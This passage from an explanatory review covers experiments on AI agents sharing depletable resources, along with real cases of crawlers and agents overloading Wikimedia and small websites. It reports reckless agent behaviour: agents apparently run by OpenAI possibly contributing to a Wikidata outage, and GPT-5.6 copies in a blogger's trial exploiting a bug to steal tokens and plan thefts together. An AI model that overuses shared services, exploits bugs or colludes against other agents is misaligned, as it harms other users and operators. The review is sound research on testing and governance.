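At the strongest setting, small groups did best of all, although few of their users had group-minded instructions. At that setting, 87% of users had Gemini with a selfish instruction. Gemini's selfish programs often start by holding back, which matters because one round in which everyone is greedy destroys the stock. In groups of four, these programs sustain the stock well. Small groups therefore also protect the resource because some programs meant to be selfish conserve it there.

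The simulation tested copying only at sizes 4 and 64, so it doesn't show at what size between them cooperation breaks down. Users saw how many others had held back but not who they were, and could not talk, punish or form agreements. Real users may also keep an assistant for reasons other than its earnings. The result is best read as a warning about large groups without institutions, since a fine or contract could remove the advantage that makes greed spread.

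### Copies that crowd together

Agents can also overload a shared resource by making the same choice. If copies of one model get the same information and respond to it in the same way, they all go to the same place, even when there is room elsewhere.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this in the minority game. In each round, eleven agents choose side A or side B at the same time. Those on the less crowded side get 1 point and the others lose 1. The agents see which side won each of the last three rounds, along with their own recent choices and payoffs. Some agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

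| Agents using Pro | Pro's average advantage per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

Pro agents' choices were correlated with each other, at about 0.24, while Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. One Pro agent can benefit from spotting a pattern in the others' choices, but when six of eleven agents favor the same choice, they tend to become the majority they are trying to avoid. In groups of eleven, Pro agents each lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 for Flash-Lite agents. Agents who flipped coins would have lost about 0.25.

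Chong and colleagues tried to make the copies choose less alike by giving each agent a private random number that it could use or ignore. In groups with six Pro agents, the correlation between them fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but these groups still did worse than the others. The agents often mentioned the number without basing their choice on it. Danassis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, learned over many rounds to use a shared signal to take turns fishing.

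The evidence is weak because each result comes from one to three runs with a single pair of models, and the lone Pro agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. Six agents that all choose the same side will be in the majority whichever side they pick, so their loss doesn't show that Pro reasoned badly about the other agents.

The minority game also has no resource that can run out. A crowded side recovers fully by the next round, as a road or server does once traffic clears. Crowding would do more lasting harm in a fishery with two lakes, where a fleet of similar agents could empty one while the other stayed full. Chong and colleagues did not test a resource that can be depleted in this way.

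## What do the experiments say about deployed AI agents?

Nearly all of these results come from simulated resources. In most of the simulations, separate users draw on one stock, what one user takes is lost to the others, and heavy use now leaves less for later. AI agents already share many resources with the first two features, but fewer with the third.

### What agents share

Willis and colleagues introduce their experiments with the example of an API, a service that other programs call over the internet, with a limit on how many requests it will answer. Many AI assistants use it, each for a different person, and they cannot identify or talk to one another. If too many of them send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for everyone.

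Agents that overload a shared API face a social dilemma, but the service recovers as soon as requests drop. An API has no stock that one greedy round could destroy, unlike the common-pool game that Willis and colleagues ran. An agent that holds back frees capacity for others at that moment but saves none for later, so patience matters much less than it does in the lake. Users of an overloaded service are more like the boats in Gordon's fishery, which crowd one another until nobody makes a profit, even if the fish survive. The owner can also give each account its own quota, so that users no longer share one limit.

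Shared processors work in much the same way, but a prepaid computing budget can run out. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a framework in which every agent has a private balance. Each model call and each day of operation reduces the balance, completed tasks and gifts from other agents add to it, and an agent drops out when its balance reaches zero. An agent that overspends in this framework mainly harms itself. A budget shared by several agents is a commons, but it usually refills on a schedule, and unspent money does not multiply the way fish left in a lake do.

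The simulated energy reserve also followed a regrowth rule from biology, refilling fastest when it was half full. A real battery does not charge this way, and it holds only the energy people put into it.

| Resource | Do users compete for it? | Does overuse now reduce later supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fishery | Yes | Yes, because fewer fish are left to breed |
| Rate-limited service | Yes, unless each user has a separate quota | No, it recovers when requests fall |
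| Shared processors | Yes | No, they are free again when the jobs end |
| Shared computing budget | Yes | Yes, until the next refill |
| Shared battery | Yes | Yes, until someone recharges it |
| Small public website | Yes, for server capacity | Server capacity recovers, but staff lose time and may restrict access |

### Crawlers and public websites

The best-documented real case involves crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. AI companies use them to collect training data. The common-pool resource here is the limited capacity of the servers that deliver the pages, not the pages, which remain available after they are copied.

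In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Going by those two figures, a bot's page view produced roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

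The difference comes from the way Wikimedia stores pages. When many people read the same article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy and can deliver it using few resources. Crawlers also visit pages that hardly anyone reads, and a central data centre has to supply those. The extra load leaves less room for surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour.

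Smaller sites have less spare capacity. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025), Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote that he spent between 20% and 100% of his working time each week fending off crawlers, and that the site still had dozens of brief outages a week. The crawlers ignored the file where a site states what bots may visit. They came from tens of thousands of addresses, none of which made more than one request in any period he measured, so blocking an address achieved nothing. A month later, in *You cannot have our user's data* (2025), he reported that SourceHut had put parts of its service behind Anubis, a program that screens out bots. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research database on a modest server that was receiving about a million requests a day, or nearly twelve a second, by the end of September 2025.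 The server timed out and needed repeated reboots.

People configured these crawlers and decided how fast they should run, so the case shows that the incentive to overuse a shared resource exists on the web, but not what an AI agent would choose. A crawler's operator gets all the data it copies, while the site and its other visitors bear most of the load. The operator may also have little reason to keep the site running, because it keeps its copy even if the site goes down, whereas a fishing fleet that empties a lake has nothing left to catch.

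Some of the overload comes from ignorance. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller note that several teams at one large company may take the same data without knowing about each other, and that newcomers do not understand the costs they cause. Wikimedia may be partly to blame. HaeB, from the team at the Wikipedia newspaper that republished the April article, replied that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to fetch them one by one. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape material that is available in bulk. If so, better downloads would remove only part of the load.

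Overuse can even lead to improvements. museum-digital (2025), a platform for museum collections, describes crawlers as a free stress test that exposes slow pages and forces staff to fix them. Overfishing does not make a fish stock more productive, though the improvements at museum-digital still required staff work.

Wikipedia depends on a slowly renewing supply of contributors, who start as readers and keep the articles up to date. Petrillo and Müller say that companies that reuse the articles should credit them so that readers return to Wikipedia. If AI products answered questions without sending people there, fewer readers might become contributors, and eventually there would be less good material for anyone to copy. Such a decline would resemble a depleted fishery much more closely than an overloaded server does, but Petrillo and Müller give no measurements of one.

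### An outage with agents in the traffic

In May 2026, automated traffic overwhelmed the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikimedia's database of facts. Half of outside requests timed out at the peak, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), and the disruption lasted nearly four days.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes an overloaded database that had begun to reject updates from Wikimedia's own software, so its information grew stale. On Friday the engineers limited the heaviest users they could find, but their sample of one request in 128 missed one of the scrapers. They found it on Monday by reading the service's own logs. Timeouts returned to their normal level once they blocked it, but the affected servers took longer to recover because they had to work through a backlog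 of updates before rejoining the service.

The notes list scrapers as the cause and name no company. On 5 October, Wikimedia announced that agents it believed were operated by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests to its sites and hundreds of thousands of queries to this service. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that Wikimedia began investigating after news that such agents had tried to use other websites for unrelated tasks. According to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the traffic "may have contributed" to the outage.

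This is closer to an agent's choice than a crawler running at a preset speed. But we can't tell from request counts whether an agent noticed the strain and carried on, or never considered it. It is also unclear whether the agents faced a dilemma among themselves. Wikimedia found no evidence that they had used its systems to coordinate. The harm also fell mainly on other people who used the service, whereas fishers who overharvest the lake lose their own future catch.

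### Five agents and a pool of tokens

In an informal trial from September 2026, described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats gave five copies of GPT-5.6 a limited number of tokens, the small units of text that a language model produces. The agents' only task was to "live as long as possible", and they could choose how. They could read and write shared files, check how many tokens they had left and take more from a common pool.

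In one run, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool with 2,000. The pool received another 1,000 after one minute and every five minutes after that. The first agent to notice the pool raced to claim the tokens, but the agents later sent one another notes and tried to collaborate.

In a separate run that went worse, each agent started with only 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in one shared file. The agents again rushed to empty the pool. They then discovered that they could take tokens from each other by entering another agent's name, and agent-1 took 1,750 from agent-3. They also used the shared file to plan such thefts together. The option to steal began as a programming mistake, which snats left in after seeing the agents use it.

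The post is anecdotal evidence from a handful of runs with no control group. The two runs differed in both the starting allowance and the message system, so we can't tell what turned the agents against each other. The instruction to survive also gave them no reason to leave anything for the others.

The pool's refills did not depend on how much the agents had left in it, so emptying it did not reduce what came later. The agents were competing over how to divide a fixed supply, which is not a tragedy of the commons, although the blogger calls it one. A small change would make the experiment a proper test. If the pool grew by half of whatever remained, an agent that emptied it would also eliminate the next refill.

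### How closely do the simulations resemble deployment?

The simulations could make deployed agents look either safer or more dangerous than they are. GovSim's artificial prompts describe the stock and the other users, and give agents the goal of long-run income. A deployed agent is more likely to be given a task, such as finding a fact in a database, without being told about the service's other users. It may therefore have less reason than the simulated fishers to hold back, and less information about when to do so. However, real services can slow down or block a heavy user, which the standard GovSim lake cannot do.

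Experiments with copies of one model partly resemble real deployments. Developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, so many agents on one service may well be copies. They would still have different users and instructions, and would share the service with some agents that run on other models. Experiments with mixed groups are more informative about these conditions, because a single careless member sometimes ruined a group of careful ones.

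Most simulated runs are also short, but a real agent may have an even shorter horizon. An assistant that books a trip stops once it has the booking, so it gains nothing if the service still works the next day. Its user might, but that affects what the assistant does only if the assistant takes it into account. The short runs may therefore be a smaller problem than the experiments' assumption that the same agents return every month.

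The small number of runs, often five per setup, is harder to defend. Willis and colleagues reduced this problem by testing programs that the models had written, which take little compute to run. They collected 9,216 programs for three games and tested each mixture of selfish and group-minded programs 200 times, but they had to reduce every decision to two options.

### People under similar rules

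If people would also catch all the fish in GovSim's lake, its results are due more to the difficulty of the situation than to a defect in language models. Piatti and colleagues didn't test human groups, so the comparison has to come from experiments with different rules.

In Koster and colleagues' laboratory game, nearly all the human groups exhausted the shared pool under equal division, while most kept it going under the learned manager. As with the language models, whether the pool lasted depended heavily on the institution around the players. But the human groups' pool regrew more slowly than GovSim's fish, so comparing survival rates doesn't show whether people or the models were more restrained.

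Experiments that gave people and machines nearly the same game had mixed results. In Cleanup, people and learning agents responded similarly to reputation. In the public-goods experiment that inspired Guzman Piedrahita's study, people gave about as much as Llama-3.3-70B did and more than three times as much as o1-mini. AI agents vary too much for one comparison with people to cover them all.

A fair comparison of agents with people would give volunteers GovSim's rules and pay them according to their catch, but it would still leave out speed. Willis and colleagues note that assistants make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one. An agent as restrained as a person in each decision could still overload a service sooner by making more decisions.

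### Testing groups before release

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. They recommend testing how well models cooperate, running open-ended simulations of groups, and studying how closely these tests and simulations match real deployments. The commons experiments most lack this comparison with real deployments. Researchers could, for example, use a website's logs to check whether agents that limit their fishing in a simulated lake also send fewer requests to an overloaded server.

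Their report classifies social dilemmas under conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, rather than miscoordination, where agents fail despite having the same goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that common standards and better error handling can fix miscoordination, but that under certain conditions agents will "inevitably" misbehave if it maximises their utility, whatever their safety training. The experiments support only part of this argument. Incentives mattered a lot, but telling GovSim's agents the sustainable catch also saved many groups without changing anyone's payoff. Agents don't reliably do what would earn them the most, and instructions or training can change what they do.

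Willis and colleagues propose that developers test a model by running its group-minded and selfish programs together in every proportion. At a minimum, the group should do well when most of its members are group-minded. Ideally, its payoff should also fall only gradually as selfish members are added. Developers can also read the programs and reject a dangerous one before anybody uses it.

This test covers one developer's model at a time, but a deployed agent will also meet other companies' agents. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose research that tests agents with varied partners, as Melting Pot did for learning agents. Even a thorough test would miss changes after release, such as users switching to whichever assistant earns them more.

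Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a fishing fleet. A hundred boats hear a warning about whales; ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time, and conclude that people need to invest as much in the conditions under which agents meet as in the behaviour of each model. The imitation experiments suggest the same danger in large groups, but only where agents that ignore the warning go unpenalised.

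### Prices, quotas and identities

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets designed for AI agents, including auctions to allocate resources fairly. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and five agents each want to send 40. The owner could auction 100 places a second, so that the most valuable requests go first and the rest wait. If the server ignored unpaid requests, the agents would no longer gain by flooding it.

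An auction decides who gets a resource, but somebody still has to decide how much to sell. A manager who auctioned more fish than the lake could replace would deplete it, however well the auction divided the catch. The outcome also depends on bidders' budgets. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people with more capable assistants may get better deals, and that agents trading faster than people can react could cause a crash like the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. They suggest partly separating agent markets from the human economy, for instance with a special currency. But no single company or government controls how separate the two are, so separating them is itself a collective-action problem.

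Quotas are simpler than markets. In April 2025, Wikimedia asked automated users of its media files to make at most two downloads at a time and to stay below 25 megabits per second. It also sells a service to heavy users and plans different levels of access with enforceable limits. Quotas, prices and fines all depend on knowing who is using the resource. The simulated contracts and reputations worked because the software recorded who had taken what, but the crawlers DeVault described changed addresses with every request. Petrillo and Müller add that any program can pretend to be a well-known bot, and that limits meant for one user can also restrict innocent users.

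In its October statement, Wikimedia asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. If only one company complied, its agents would be the easiest to restrict, while its competitors' agents could continue unrecognised. Getting companies to identify their agents may therefore require a rule that applies to all of them, or a benefit such as faster access for identified agents.
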